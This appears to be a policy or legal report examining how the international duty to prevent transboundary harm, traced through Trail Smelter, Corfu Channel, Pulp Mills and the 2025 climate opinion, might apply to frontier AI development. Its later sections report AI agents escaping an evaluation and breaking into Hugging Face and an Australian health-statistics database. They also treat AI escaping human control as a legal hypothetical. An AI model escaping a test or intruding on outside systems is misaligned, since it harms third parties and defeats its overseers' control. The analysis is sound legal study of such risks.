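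In 1931 a joint commission of the two countries proposed that the farmers receive $350,000, far less than they wanted, and the United States rejected the proposal. In 1935 both governments agreed to arbitration by an American, a Canadian and a Belgian (*Trail smelter case*, Reports of International Arbitral Awards, 1941). The tribunal had to apply American law and practice as well as international law, according to extracts in *Trail Smelter Arbitration* (1941). Both governments promised in advance to carry out its decision. Canada also agreed to pay the $350,000 for damage before 1932, so the tribunal dealt only with later damage.

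The United States claimed about $2 million, partly on the theory that the gas stunted plants that showed no burns. The arbitrators were not convinced. In 1938 they awarded $78,000 for all the damage between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law. They postponed their decision about the future and put the smelter under a trial regime while they studied the fumes. Two scientists, one named by each government, supervised the regime, according to the Portuguese article *Direito Internacional do Ambiente*.

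The final Trail Smelter award of 1941 limited its rule against injuring another state by fumes to cases where the consequences are serious and the injury is proved by clear and convincing evidence. No international tribunal had ruled on air pollution before, so the arbitrators relied on US Supreme Court cases between American states and a Swiss dispute between cantons over a shooting range.

The arbitrators then wrote operating rules for the smelter that capped its hourly sulphur emissions according to the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence of the air. In the growing season the cap ranged from 11 tons an hour in the best conditions to zero around dawn in the worst. The company also had to run gas recorders along the valley. If the wind was unfavourable during the growing season and the recorder at Columbia Gardens showed at least 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide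 for two 20-minute periods in a row, the plant had to cut its emissions by four tons an hour, or stop them completely if turbulence was bad. It could return to normal only after three periods at 0.2 parts per million or less. From 1943 either government could ask for changes, and if the other refused, scientists would decide. The award also provided for compensation if the fumes did damage while the smelter was obeying the rules.

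This is the nearest precedent for what many exposed states want, because outsiders wrote a detailed, binding technical standard for a private company in another country. But Canada had agreed to let them, and the award came after years of visible damage. It dealt with one plant and one gas that instruments could measure, and compliance had become cheaper because the company had learned to turn the captured sulphur dioxide into fertiliser. The case shows that a tribunal can write such a standard when both governments ask it to. It is weak evidence that an exposed state could obtain one before harm occurs, or from a host that refuses to arbitrate.

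### Mines in the Corfu Channel

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Albania denied knowing about the mines, whereas Canada could hardly deny knowing about the fumes. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, which never established who had laid the mines.

In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that Albania should have warned British ships about mines in its waters. The Court based this duty on "elementary considerations of humanity", and held more generally that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. It did not accept Albania's control of the waters as sufficient proof that Albania knew about the mines, but it let Britain rely on indirect evidence because a state can seldom collect direct proof on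 another state's territory. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and experts thought that lookouts on the coast would have noticed anyone laying mines, so the Court concluded that Albania must have known.

*Corfu Channel* extended the reasoning in *Trail Smelter* beyond pollution. Albania was responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters, whether or not it had laid them. But the judgment depended on Albania's knowledge of the mines, so a state that did not know about a danger in its territory might have escaped responsibility.

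Governments adopted the Rio Declaration at the UN's environment conference in 1992. Its Principle 2 recognises each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources, and makes each state responsible for ensuring that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment elsewhere. It nearly repeats a principle from the Stockholm Declaration of 1972, but adds that states may follow their own development policies as well as environmental ones. Neither declaration is a treaty, but the Court confirmed in 1996 that this duty had become part of international law. Lawyers have mostly taken Principle 2 to require care, because hardly any industry could operate if all damage abroad were forbidden, as the principle literally says.

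### The articles of 2001

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) give governments a procedure to follow, which the principle alone does not. The articles apply to lawful activities that risk significant harm to people, property or the environment in another state "through their physical consequences". The two states need not share a border.

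The Commission required physical consequences to exclude the effects of monetary, social and economic policies. If a rise in interest rates ruins a neighbour's exporters, the articles don't apply. The activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must follow from that quality. In the Commission's example, the articles cover the danger that stockpiled weapons will explode by accident, but not the danger that the government will use them in a war.

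The articles define risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Suppose a country plans a laboratory for deadly viruses, and each year there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that a virus will escape and kill a large number of people next door. The articles probably cover the laboratory, even though the neighbours will most likely never suffer any harm. They would not cover a 1-in-10,000 chance of spoiling one farmer's harvest. The Commission gives no figures, but says that probability and magnitude together must reach a significant level. "Significant" means more than detectable, but not necessarily serious.

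A host state cannot avoid the duty by underestimating the risk, because the test is what a properly informed observer would have known. It is not responsible for dangers nobody could have foreseen, but it must keep looking for new ones. An activity that seemed safe at first can come under the articles when new research exposes a weakness.

For the laboratory, the procedure would be roughly this:

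1. The host requires the laboratory to get government permission before it opens and before any major change. Existing laboratories need permission too.
2. Before it decides, the host makes sure that someone assesses the possible harm abroad. Usually the operator does the work, but the host is responsible for the conclusions.
3. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the host notifies the states likely to be affected and sends them the technical information behind it. It then waits up to six months for their reply before deciding.
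4. Any of these states may ask for consultations, in which all of them look for preventive measures they can accept.
5. If they cannot agree, the host may still let the laboratory open, but it must take the neighbours' interests into account.
6. While the laboratory operates, the states exchange information about its risks, and the host keeps emergency plans ready.

Under the fifth step, the neighbours have no veto. The Commission relied on the *Lake Lanoux* award of 1957, in which a tribunal let France divert water that would have flowed into Spain, as long as it returned the same amount. France had to negotiate in good faith but didn't need Spain's permission.

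During the consultations, the states are supposed to strike an "equitable balance of interests". They compare the risk with the importance of the activity to the host, and consider whether the host could do the work elsewhere or more safely. They also look at the precautions the neighbour takes in its own comparable activities, so a country with lax safety standards in its virus laboratories would have trouble demanding strict ones from the host. The operator or the host normally pays for prevention, but a neighbour that wants more protection than the host must provide may have to contribute.

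This balancing weakens the main duty. Article 3 requires all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm or at least minimise the risk, which the commentary defines as reducing the possibility of harm "to the lowest point". But under the commentary on Article 10, prevention should not cost so much that the activity stops being economically viable. If making the laboratory safe would cost so much that it had to close, the two passages conflict. The host could look for an alternative to the activity, but the articles do not require it to adopt one.

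A neighbour that suspects a danger it has not been told about can also ask the host to reconsider under Article 11, if it has reasonable grounds and sets them out in writing. If the host still sees no risk, it must give documented reasons, and the neighbour can then insist on consultations. During these, the host must take feasible precautions if asked and, "where appropriate", suspend the activity for a reasonable time. This is the closest thing to a right to halt dangerous work, but the suspension is only temporary, and the neighbour needs evidence that the host may be keeping to itself.

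Article 14 lets the host withhold information that is vital to its national security or would reveal industrial secrets or intellectual property. The host must still provide as much as it can, including a general description of the risk and the harm that might follow. The Commission called this exception narrow, but it could become wide in practice because the host is the first to decide what is vital.

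The Commission recommended that states turn the articles into a convention, but in 2001 the General Assembly only took note of them. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty based on the articles, and none has followed. The articles therefore bind a state only where they reflect customary international law. Pemmaraju thinks judges have since confirmed the main elements: care in proportion to the risk, permission based on an assessment, and cooperation with the states in danger. He helped draft the articles, so he is not a neutral source, but the decisions support much of his view. They give far less support to details such as the six-month wait.

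### How much care a government owes

The oldest argument about due diligence arose from the American Civil War, when Britain, though neutral, failed to stop a shipyard near Liverpool from building the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy. The ship captured or destroyed about 65 Northern merchant ships. In the arbitration that followed, Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their own affairs, while the United States wanted care in proportion to the danger. In 1872 the tribunal leaned towards the American view and objected that Britain had overlooked its duty to strengthen laws that were too weak.

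The International Law Commission also ties the level of care to the degree of danger. A very hazardous activity requires much stricter rules and more vigorous enforcement than an ordinary factory, and the standard rises as technology and scientific knowledge advance. The standard is higher for a rich state with a capable administration than for a poor one, although a poor state must still monitor hazardous activities on its territory.

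If a private company runs the activity, the government has to set up suitable regulation and apply it, but does not have to manage the activity itself. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel poisoned the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not taken due care to prevent the accident through adequate regulation.

In a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that precaution is part of due diligence. Under its test, which Pemmaraju quotes, a state fails to take due care if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the evidence is insufficient to prove the danger. The chamber was stricter about compensation, holding that a state is liable for damage by a mining company it sponsors only if the claimant proves that the state's own failure caused the damage.

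### A pulp mill, a dredger and a road

Argentina and Uruguay share the River Uruguay under a 1975 treaty that requires each to inform the other, through a joint commission, about projects that could harm the river. Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on its bank without informing Argentina in time. In the *Pulp Mills* judgment of 2010, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken these procedural rules, but that Argentina had not proved any harmful pollution from the one mill that had opened, in 2007. Argentina wanted that mill dismantled, but the court held that a declaration of Uruguay's wrongful conduct was enough, and the mill stayed open.

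The judgment matters for states without such a treaty because the Court also found a duty under general international law. A state must assess the environmental impact of a planned industrial activity that may cause significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource. The Court left the content of the assessment to each state's own law. It did not give Argentina a veto, and once the negotiations had failed, Uruguay could go ahead at its own risk.

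In 2015 the Court decided two cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua together, one about Nicaragua's dredging of the San Juan River on their border and the other about a road Costa Rica had built along its bank. The judges set out a sequence that resembles the one in the 2001 articles. A state first checks whether its project risks causing significant transboundary harm. If so, it does a full assessment, and if that confirms the risk, it notifies and consults its neighbour.

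Nicaragua's dredging was too limited to pose such a risk, so Nicaragua did not need to assess its impact abroad or notify Costa Rica. Costa Rica's road did pose one, and Costa Rica broke the law by building it without an assessment. But the road had added at most about 2% to the sediment in the river, and Nicaragua could not show that this had done significant harm, so it received a declaration that Costa Rica had broken the law but no money. Nicaragua did have to pay Costa Rica for environmental damage on Costa Rican territory that it had occupied, where its workers had dug channels. Costa Rica did not have to prove carelessness in that case because Nicaragua had violated its sovereignty.

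Because Costa Rica had skipped the assessment, the Court saw no need to decide whether it should also have notified Nicaragua. A host state that never looks for a risk can be in breach, but its neighbour will get no warning and may learn about the project only when construction begins.

Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, distinguishes the duty's backward-looking side, which deals with harm that has already happened, from its forward-looking side, which is meant to prevent harm. She writes that no judgment has found a breach of the forward-looking side without material harm. That is true of the duty to prevent harm itself, but the International Court of Justice found both Uruguay and Costa Rica in breach of procedural duties without proof of significant harm. An exposed state can therefore win a case before an accident, but on this record it would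 win a statement that the host state should have followed the procedure.

### The climate opinion of 2025

In an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice applied the duty of prevention to greenhouse gases, which come from every country and mix in the atmosphere. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The judges held unanimously that customary law requires states to prevent significant harm to the climate system, in addition to their obligations under climate treaties. The opinion is not binding, but states and courts take the Court's statements of the law seriously.

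The Court described the standard of care as stringent because the danger is grave. A state has to use all the means at its disposal, including laws, enforcement and supervision of private companies. The care required depends on the available science, relevant international standards and the state's own capabilities. A government that fails to regulate private emitters can be in breach, and the wrongful act is its lack of care rather than the emissions themselves.

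The Court treated precaution as part of due diligence, as the seabed chamber had done, so scientific uncertainty alone does not excuse delay. But climate change was a fairly easy case for this rule because the judges could rely on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the participating states accepted as the best available science. The Court did not have to decide how much care a state owes when respected experts disagree about whether the danger exists.

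The opinion's boldest finding is that any state may invoke a breach of the duty to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, even if it has suffered no particular harm. The Court classified this duty as an obligation *erga omnes*, one that each state owes to the international community as a whole. Such a state can demand that the breach stop and not recur, and that the victims receive reparation. A state that wants compensation for itself must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and its own losses. The Court said this would be difficult but not impossible for climate damage.

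A month later the Institute of International Law, an association of leading international lawyers, took a similar view in its *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025). Any state may act on a breach concerning the high seas, the deep seabed or the atmosphere outside national airspace. The resolution doesn't cover damage within a single country, and the Court was speaking of greenhouse gases. It therefore remains doubtful whether Kenya could bring a case if another smelter poisoned farms in Washington.

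### What an exposed state can demand

The demands that an exposed state might make do not all have the same support in law.

| Demand | Position in law |
|---|---|
| Care in proportion to the danger | Settled custom, but it leaves the choice of precautions largely to the host |
| An assessment before work begins | Custom where there is a risk of significant harm; the host decides most of its content |
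| Warning and consultation | Custom once an assessment confirms the risk; the 2001 articles let the host withhold secrets |
| Suspension during consultations | In the 2001 articles "where appropriate"; doubtful as custom |
| A veto over the activity | None |
| A set technical standard | None unless the host agrees to one, as Canada did by going to arbitration |

Even the well-supported demands can be hard to enforce, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The 2001 articles would have helped a little by allowing either state to insist on an impartial fact-finding commission if the two could not agree on how to settle a dispute. The commission could not have imposed a solution, but the states would have had to consider its findings in good faith.

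The law sets no fixed standard of care, but accepted international standards partly fill the gap. The International Law Commission says the duty of prevention requires a host to pass laws that incorporate these standards, which serve as a reference point for judging whether its precautions are suitable. International standards are also among the factors that determine due care in both the climate opinion and the Institute's resolution. If most governments and companies accepted a particular test for virus laboratories, a host that ignored it would find it harder to argue that it had been careful, even if it had never signed an agreement to use it. But one country's proposal is not an accepted standard, and a host whose own industry dominates the field can do a lot to prevent its acceptance.

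The Commission may eventually make the duty more precise. In 2024 it added due diligence across international law to its long-term programme of work, a topic that extends beyond the environmental disputes that have shaped most of the law so far. Its work on hazardous activities took decades, so states worried about a danger today would be unwise to wait for the result.

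## Whether that law reaches AI development

No international court has applied the duty of prevention to an AI system. The cases behind the duty concern fumes, mines, rivers and greenhouse gases, so a state that invoked it against the host of a frontier laboratory would have to argue by analogy. The analogy works better for some elements of the duty than for others.

### Harm through software

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles cover harm only if it comes from the physical consequences of an activity. The American government could argue that when an AI agent copies a foreign database, the damage is not physical, so the articles do not apply.

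The argument is weak for the accidents that exposed states fear most. If a runaway agent stopped a hospital's ventilators, patients would die, and the software would only have carried the harm across the border, as the wind did at Trail. Damage that stays inside computers is harder to classify, because the Commission had little reason in 2001 to consider whether a signal in a cable is a physical consequence.

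According to CCDCOE, the Tallinn Manual, an influential restatement of international law for cyber operations, concludes that transboundary harm need not involve physical damage or injury. Walton, in *Duties Owed* (2017), also counts intangible economic damage. Her main example is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the United States blamed on North Korea. The attackers destroyed 3,000 computers and 800 servers, and the company put its costs at $15 million or more. Walton argues that a state behind such an attack should have to pay even if it broke no other rule of international law. But her argument concerns state-sponsored attacks and her remedy is mainly payment, so it gives states exposed to AI risk little help in demanding safety rules.

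### What governments say about cyberspace

The Tallinn Manual is also of limited use to exposed states. It accepts that a state must act against a harmful cyber operation that it knows about on its territory, but it rejects a general duty to take preventive measures in advance, which is most of what the exposed states want.

Governments disagree even about the narrower duty. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regard due diligence in cyberspace as binding law. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have expressed doubts, partly because a UN expert group put much the same idea on a list of voluntary norms in 2015. In 2021 the US government said it had not found the state practice needed to support a general obligation of due diligence.

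That statement leaves room for the United States to accept a due diligence duty to control pollution from smelters while rejecting such a duty for software. An exposed state would therefore do better to describe frontier AI as a hazardous industry than as a source of hacking. The description is fair for training a very capable system, which takes an industrial plant and may endanger people abroad in many ways. It is less convincing when one agent breaks into one database, because that break-in looks like an ordinary cyber intrusion except that no human chose the target.

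### A private company and its government

OpenAI is not part of the American state, and the United States does not automatically answer for what the company's agents do. But the government can still breach its own duty of prevention by failing to supervise the company. The smelter at Trail, for example, was privately owned. *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm* (Miller 2023) restates the rule to cover private activity that a state "facilitated or tolerated", and calls this regulatory failure. This is the easiest element for an exposed state to establish.

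The claimant still has more to prove when a private American company's agent breaks into a foreign government's computers than when American intelligence officers do. Some states, including France, would call the officers' entry itself a violation of sovereignty. If the company's agent did it, the claimant would have to show that the American government was careless.

For this purpose, the US government includes the American states, because a federal country is responsible internationally for what its states do. California's law on reporting safety incidents therefore counts in favour of the United States, but a failure to enforce that law would count against it.

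### What Washington could have foreseen

Before the summer of 2026, an American official might have said that the danger of AI agents escaping a test and attacking outsiders was theoretical. Hardly anyone could say that after the intrusion at Hugging Face and the UN panel's warning about failures that spread across borders. If a government let the same kind of test continue without better safeguards, it would have trouble claiming that it could not have foreseen another attack.

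But those events made only one kind of harm clearly foreseeable. An agent that breaks into a computer is still very far from a system that nobody can stop. By comparison, scholars whom Sulyok cites argue that some dangers of solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, are legally foreseeable because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has described them with high confidence. In particular, temperatures would jump if a country began spraying particles into the stratosphere and then stopped. Nobody has described a severe loss of control over AI with similar confidence, and the UN's AI panel does not predict one.

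Exposed states could reply that the seabed chamber's test requires only plausible indications of a risk. The warnings of respected scientists may well meet that test. If so, the United States would have to investigate the danger and take some precautions, but a judge could hardly treat the catastrophe as an established risk.

Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity who wrote about AI and cyber operations in March 2026, would not require a government to foresee an accident in much detail. A state that releases a poorly tested system into connected networks knows that the system may spread or that outsiders may manipulate it, so he would treat the predictable results as foreseeable even if nobody can explain what the system did. He would make an exception for highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation. Marques is writing about systems that states deploy themselves. The US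 government could say that it knows much less about a private laboratory's system, but it could then be asked why it did not require the laboratory to share that information.

### Small breaches and large risks

Most intrusions by an AI agent would probably fall below the threshold of significant harm. Walton, following the Chinese jurist Xue Hanqin, defines this as damage greater than the nuisance that states normally tolerate from one another. An agent that only reads some files may not reach that level. Together, a thousand intrusions that each cost $50,000 to repair would do $50 million of damage, but a claimant would have to show that they all came from the same failure of supervision.

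Training a frontier model raises the opposite problem. The possible harm is easily large enough, but the 2001 articles weigh it together with its probability, which nobody can measure here. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand will conclude that the risk far exceeds the threshold, while one that doesn't consider catastrophe a real possibility will conclude that the threshold isn't met. Judges would have to rely on expert evidence, and the experts disagree about the probability.

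### Causation when nobody gave the order

Marques separates two questions about cause: whether the harm would have happened without the disputed conduct, and whether the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to hold somebody responsible. Investigators may be able to answer the first question, which is factual, more precisely from the company's logs than they could from any gas recorder at Trail.

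A defendant could argue that the agent's own choice broke the chain of causation, because nobody told it to leave the test. But the mill owner had to pay for the flooded mine even though nobody directed the water there. Stuxnet, a malicious program, reportedly targeted particular industrial control systems and then spread to other computers. Marques thinks the spread was foreseeable because that kind of risk is inherent in such software. An agent that a company trains to find weaknesses in computer networks seems similar. Liability is harder to argue when a developer publishes a model's files and somebody in a third country removes the safeguards, because a person has then made a separate choice.

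The more serious difficulty is proving that the government's inaction caused the harm. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. It awarded Bosnia no money for this, because Bosnia had not shown with sufficient certainty that proper efforts by Serbia would have averted the killings. By the same reasoning, a claimant in an AI case would have to show that the precaution the United States should have imposed would have prevented the harm. That might be fairly easy if the missing precaution was disconnecting a test from the internet, but it might be impossible if it was a test for dangerous intentions that no one knows how to make reliable.

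### The care a capable state owes

Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, lists factors that raise or lower the care a state owes, including its knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source, the probability and severity of the harm, and the vulnerability of the people in danger. Nearly all of these support a strict standard for the United States, which can regulate any laboratory on its territory, has many of the world's leading experts, and in 2023 founded an institute to test AI models. China could not easily plead a lack of capacity either, because its authorities already review chatbots before companies may offer them to the public.

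The United States would have a defence. Hacking is a crime under American law, some developers give the government early access to their models, and the companies in the White House accord have promised outside audits. Due diligence does not require a state to succeed in preventing harm, or to order precautions that do not yet exist.

The voluntary parts of that defence are the weakest, because companies can abandon their promises. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice expected states to regulate private companies and enforce the rules. On present evidence, an exposed state would have a reasonable argument that the United States has taken too little care over the testing of agents, because the danger from agents has already appeared and the remedies are fairly well understood.

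It is unclear how early the strict standard begins. Sulyok notes that lawyers have not settled whether research on geoengineering requires as much care as its use. A developer could similarly argue that a model in training deserves lighter rules than a product with millions of users. That argument would make little sense if the model could escape during research, as the agents at Hugging Face did when they broke out of an evaluation.

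### The dispute over COVID-19

Lawyers have already debated whether to extend the duty to pandemics. COVID-19 caused perhaps 20 million deaths, and according to the leading theories, the outbreak began in or near Wuhan. Miller argues that China may be responsible under the rule from *Trail Smelter* if a failure of regulation there caused the pandemic, though he does not try to establish whether it did. *Corfu Channel* is important to his argument because it involved no pollution. *All Roads Lead to the Hague?* (2021) concludes that the pandemic did significant transboundary harm to most countries.

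Young (2021), in *State Responsibility for COVID-19*, draws criteria for transboundary harm from treaties and earlier cases and concludes that international contagion does not meet them. She adds that calling it transboundary harm would threaten the position of the individual in international law. A virus usually crosses a border inside a person, so a rule that treats infection like pollution comes close to treating the traveller as a pollutant. Some writers have applied similar reasoning to refugees, treating the people fleeing as the harm. This concern does not apply to AI, because software can cross a border without anyone travelling.

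*China's State Responsibility for the Global Spread of Covid19* (2023), a brief from the Indian think tank ORF, makes an objection that does apply. It points out that no precedent extends the rule to the pandemic, and argues that the main disputes over shared rivers were decided on whether a state had followed the right procedure, with little weight given to the damage. If that is how the duty works in practice, the United States could satisfy it with only an impact assessment and a few letters to other states.

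The International Health Regulations require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. No treaty sets such a deadline for AI accidents, so an AI claimant would lack a rule that states with a grievance against China over COVID-19 could cite. Even so, no government took China to an international court. The American state of Missouri sued China in a US court, but an appeals court threw out most of the case because foreign states have immunity. In 2025 Missouri won about $24 billion on the remaining claim, that China had hoarded protective equipment, in a case in which China took no part.

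### An obligation to prevent extinction

Druzin and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by combining precaution with human rights. Their argument has six steps:

1. Many experts believe that AI could escape human control and cause human extinction. Scientists disagree about whether the threat exists at all, but it may be too late to act once they agree.
2. The precautionary principle applies to such threats. It began in environmental law, but treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and the world trade rules on food safety also contain versions of it, so it is now a general principle of international law.
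3. The principle obliges states to act, and does not merely permit them to. The seabed chamber made precaution part of due diligence. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights relied on the principle when it found that Romania had failed to assess certain industrial risks properly and inform the public.
4. The expected benefits of AI do not excuse delay. International law refers to "cost-effective" measures, which means choosing the cheapest way to reach a goal. It does not mean that a government may drop the goal because the benefits of ignoring it look larger.
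5. The right to life requires a state to protect people from foreseeable dangers, including those that private companies create. The danger need not be imminent, and it need not come from a human being.
6. The state owes this protection to people abroad if the danger comes from its territory.

The paper concludes that states must regulate AI. The European Court of Human Rights has said that laws on dangerous activities should govern their licensing, operation, security and supervision, and the paper applies this to AI. If an AI system caused deaths, states would also have to investigate and prosecute those responsible.

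The fourth step answers a common objection, made by the legal scholar John McGinnis, that regulation would sacrifice benefits that are certain because of a threat on which experts disagree. Critics of precaution often cite the American law professor Cass Sunstein, who thinks it can paralyse governments. But Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good reply to anyone who would wait for proof, but it doesn't settle how much added safety would justify delaying a new medicine by a year.

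The second and third steps are more doubtful, and the paper cites much of the evidence against them. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Appellate Body said that precaution had yet to be authoritatively formulated outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary rule. The climate opinion has since strengthened precaution considerably, but only for the environment.

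Even lawyers who accept the principle may think it permits precautions without requiring them. On that reading, Kenya could restrict a model it suspected was dangerous without waiting for proof, but the United States would not have to restrain the laboratory that made it. Druzin and colleagues would go much further and make developers show that their products are safe before selling them. They acknowledge that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in *Pulp Mills*.

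### Human rights beyond the border

The sixth step depends on how far a state's human rights duties reach. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty that protects the right to life, obliges each state to respect the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, reads this broadly and says that a state must also control activities on its territory that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on lives elsewhere.

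The United States has long rejected the idea that the Covenant protects people outside American territory. China signed the treaty in 1998 but never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues also rely on a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that states can be responsible for harm that activities at home cause to people abroad. But the United States has not accepted that court's jurisdiction. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view. Six young Portuguese had brought a climate case against Portugal and 32 other countries, and the court refused to let it proceed against the other 32.

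Two of the cases cited for this argument support it only in part. In the first, Palestinian villagers complained to the Committee that Canada had failed to control two companies registered in Quebec, which were building homes on the villagers' land. The Committee accepted that a state may sometimes have to control what its companies do abroad, but dismissed the complaint because the link with Canada was too weak. In the second, *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, Torres Strait islanders said that rising seas would make their home uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The Committee considered this future danger, as Druzin and colleagues report, but found no violation of the right to life because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. It did find that Australia had violated their rights to private life, family, home and culture.

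For extinction, however, the border may not matter very much. A disaster that killed everyone would kill Americans too, so a duty to protect people inside the United States would require the same precautions as a duty to protect Kenyans. Kenya is also a party to the Covenant, and every party has a legal interest in the others' compliance. Kenya could therefore argue that the United States is failing to protect Americans, without having to prove that it owes Kenyans anything. This argument is stronger than the one that relies on duties abroad, but it covers only disasters that would also threaten many American lives. It would not help if an American AI agent disabled hospitals only in Kenya.

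### Australia against the United States

The case of the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian database of statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, can help show how the law might apply. Suppose the Australian government brought a claim against the United States, even though the two countries are close allies and Australia does not want a public quarrel.

Australia would mainly argue that the United States failed in its duty of prevention by letting a developer run an agent without adequate safeguards. It might also cite *Corfu Channel*, but Albania knew about the mines in that case. Australia's own published view also depends on knowledge. In 2017 it said that a state aware of a wrongful cyber operation from its territory should take reasonable steps to end it if it can. If American officials learned about the agent only afterwards, Australia could not use that rule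 and would have to rely on the broader duty to prevent.

Australia would need to prove several things:

- the agent was operating under American jurisdiction when it entered the database;
- the intrusion did significant harm, or the activity carried a risk of it;
- the American authorities knew or should have known that agents of this kind could escape;
- a reasonable precaution was available, and it would probably have stopped the intrusion.

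Most of the evidence would be on OpenAI's computers. Australia could ask the judges to draw conclusions from indirect evidence, as Britain did over the mines. It would also want to avoid the *Trail Smelter* standard of clear and convincing evidence. Miller explains that the arbitrators took this standard from American law, which the two governments had told them to apply, and that international disputes usually require less proof.

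Whether the risk was foreseeable would also depend on when the agent entered the database. If it entered after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the risk was plainly foreseeable. If it entered before, Australia would have to rely on earlier warnings.

The harm is the weakest part of Australia's case. If the agent only read statistics that identified nobody, the damage might be little more than the cost of investigating the breach and securing the system. Australia would probably do better to complain that nobody had assessed the danger to foreign networks before the test, since Costa Rica broke the law by skipping an assessment even though its road was not proven to have caused significant harm. The United States would answer that the court was ruling on construction beside a shared river.

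If Australia won, it could expect a declaration that the United States had broken the law. The judges might order the United States to end any continuing breach, and perhaps to give assurances that it would not happen again. Miller's model also reduces compensation when the victim contributed to the harm. If the breach had cost Australia A$6 million and poor security at the database accounted for a third of that, Australia would receive A$4 million, a trivial sum to the United States and even to OpenAI.

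The claim would probably never get that far, because no court could hear it without American consent. The United States used to accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance for many disputes, but it gave notice of withdrawal in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it there. Australia would need a special agreement like the one Canada signed over the smelter. Druzin and colleagues prefer human rights law partly because it already has bodies that can hear complaints. The United States and Australia have both accepted a procedure that lets one state complain about another to the Human Rights Committee. But the Committee cannot issue a binding judgment, and the agent, which read statistics, did not threaten anyone's life.

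Australia could more easily act against OpenAI itself. In a later dispute over the Trail smelter, about slag in the Columbia River, members of the Colville tribes sued the smelter's owner in an American court. In 2006 the court let them rely on American environmental law because the pollution had caused damage in the United States. Australian authorities could likewise apply Australian law to OpenAI for what its agent did in Australia. That might lead to a fine or compensation, but it would not oblige the American government to regulate anyone.

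### A duty of care is not a set of standards

Suppose that the United States agreed to a hearing after all and lost. Australia might want three rules: developers must keep agents off the internet during hacking tests, an independent auditor must approve the most dangerous tests, and the government must warn affected countries within 72 hours of an escape. The judges could find that the United States had done too little and still order none of these. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, the duty requires reasonable measures but does not specify their form. The American government could instead introduce licences, criminal penalties for careless testing or unlimited liability for the developer, and Australia would have no right to insist on its own rules.

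The human rights argument comes somewhat closer to requiring standards, because it requires a legal framework for the whole activity. But the European Court leaves states considerable freedom to choose their measures, and Druzin and colleagues do not say which rules a state should adopt. Two countries could both meet that requirement with completely different tests and thresholds.

A general duty becomes a specific rule only when there is one sensible way to fulfil it. Keeping agents off the internet during hacking tests may be such a case, because it is fairly cheap and the 2026 intrusions showed what can happen otherwise. A government that allowed such tests on a live connection, without an equally good safeguard, would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable care. But experts still disagree about the capability at which a developer should have to stop training, and about how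 to test whether a model would resist human control. On these questions, almost any serious attempt by the United States could count as reasonable care, including one that Australia considered far too weak.

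## What exposed states obtained in earlier disputes

Exposed states have confronted more powerful ones over dangerous technology before, and courts helped them less than they had hoped. Four of the best-documented disputes involve nuclear technology: French weapons tests in the Pacific, a Soviet satellite that fell on Canada, the Chernobyl disaster, and a lawsuit by the Marshall Islands against countries with nuclear weapons. These are too few to estimate how often such claims succeed, but their different outcomes give some idea of what to expect after an AI accident.

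### French fallout in the Pacific

France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia every year from 1966 to 1972 except 1969. Its main site, Mururoa atoll, is about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. Australia complained that fallout was landing on its territory, while France maintained that the amounts were negligible and endangered nobody's health there.

In January 1973 a newly elected Australian government asked France to promise to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests. France refused, and on 9 May Australia and New Zealand each sued it at the International Court of Justice. Australia asked the Court to declare further atmospheric tests unlawful and forbid them, but did not ask for money. It relied on a 1928 treaty on settling disputes, which it and France had both joined, and on the two countries' declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction. France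 had excluded national defence from its declaration and considered the treaty obsolete. It told the judges that they were "manifestly not competent" (International Court of Justice, 1974) and never appeared in court.

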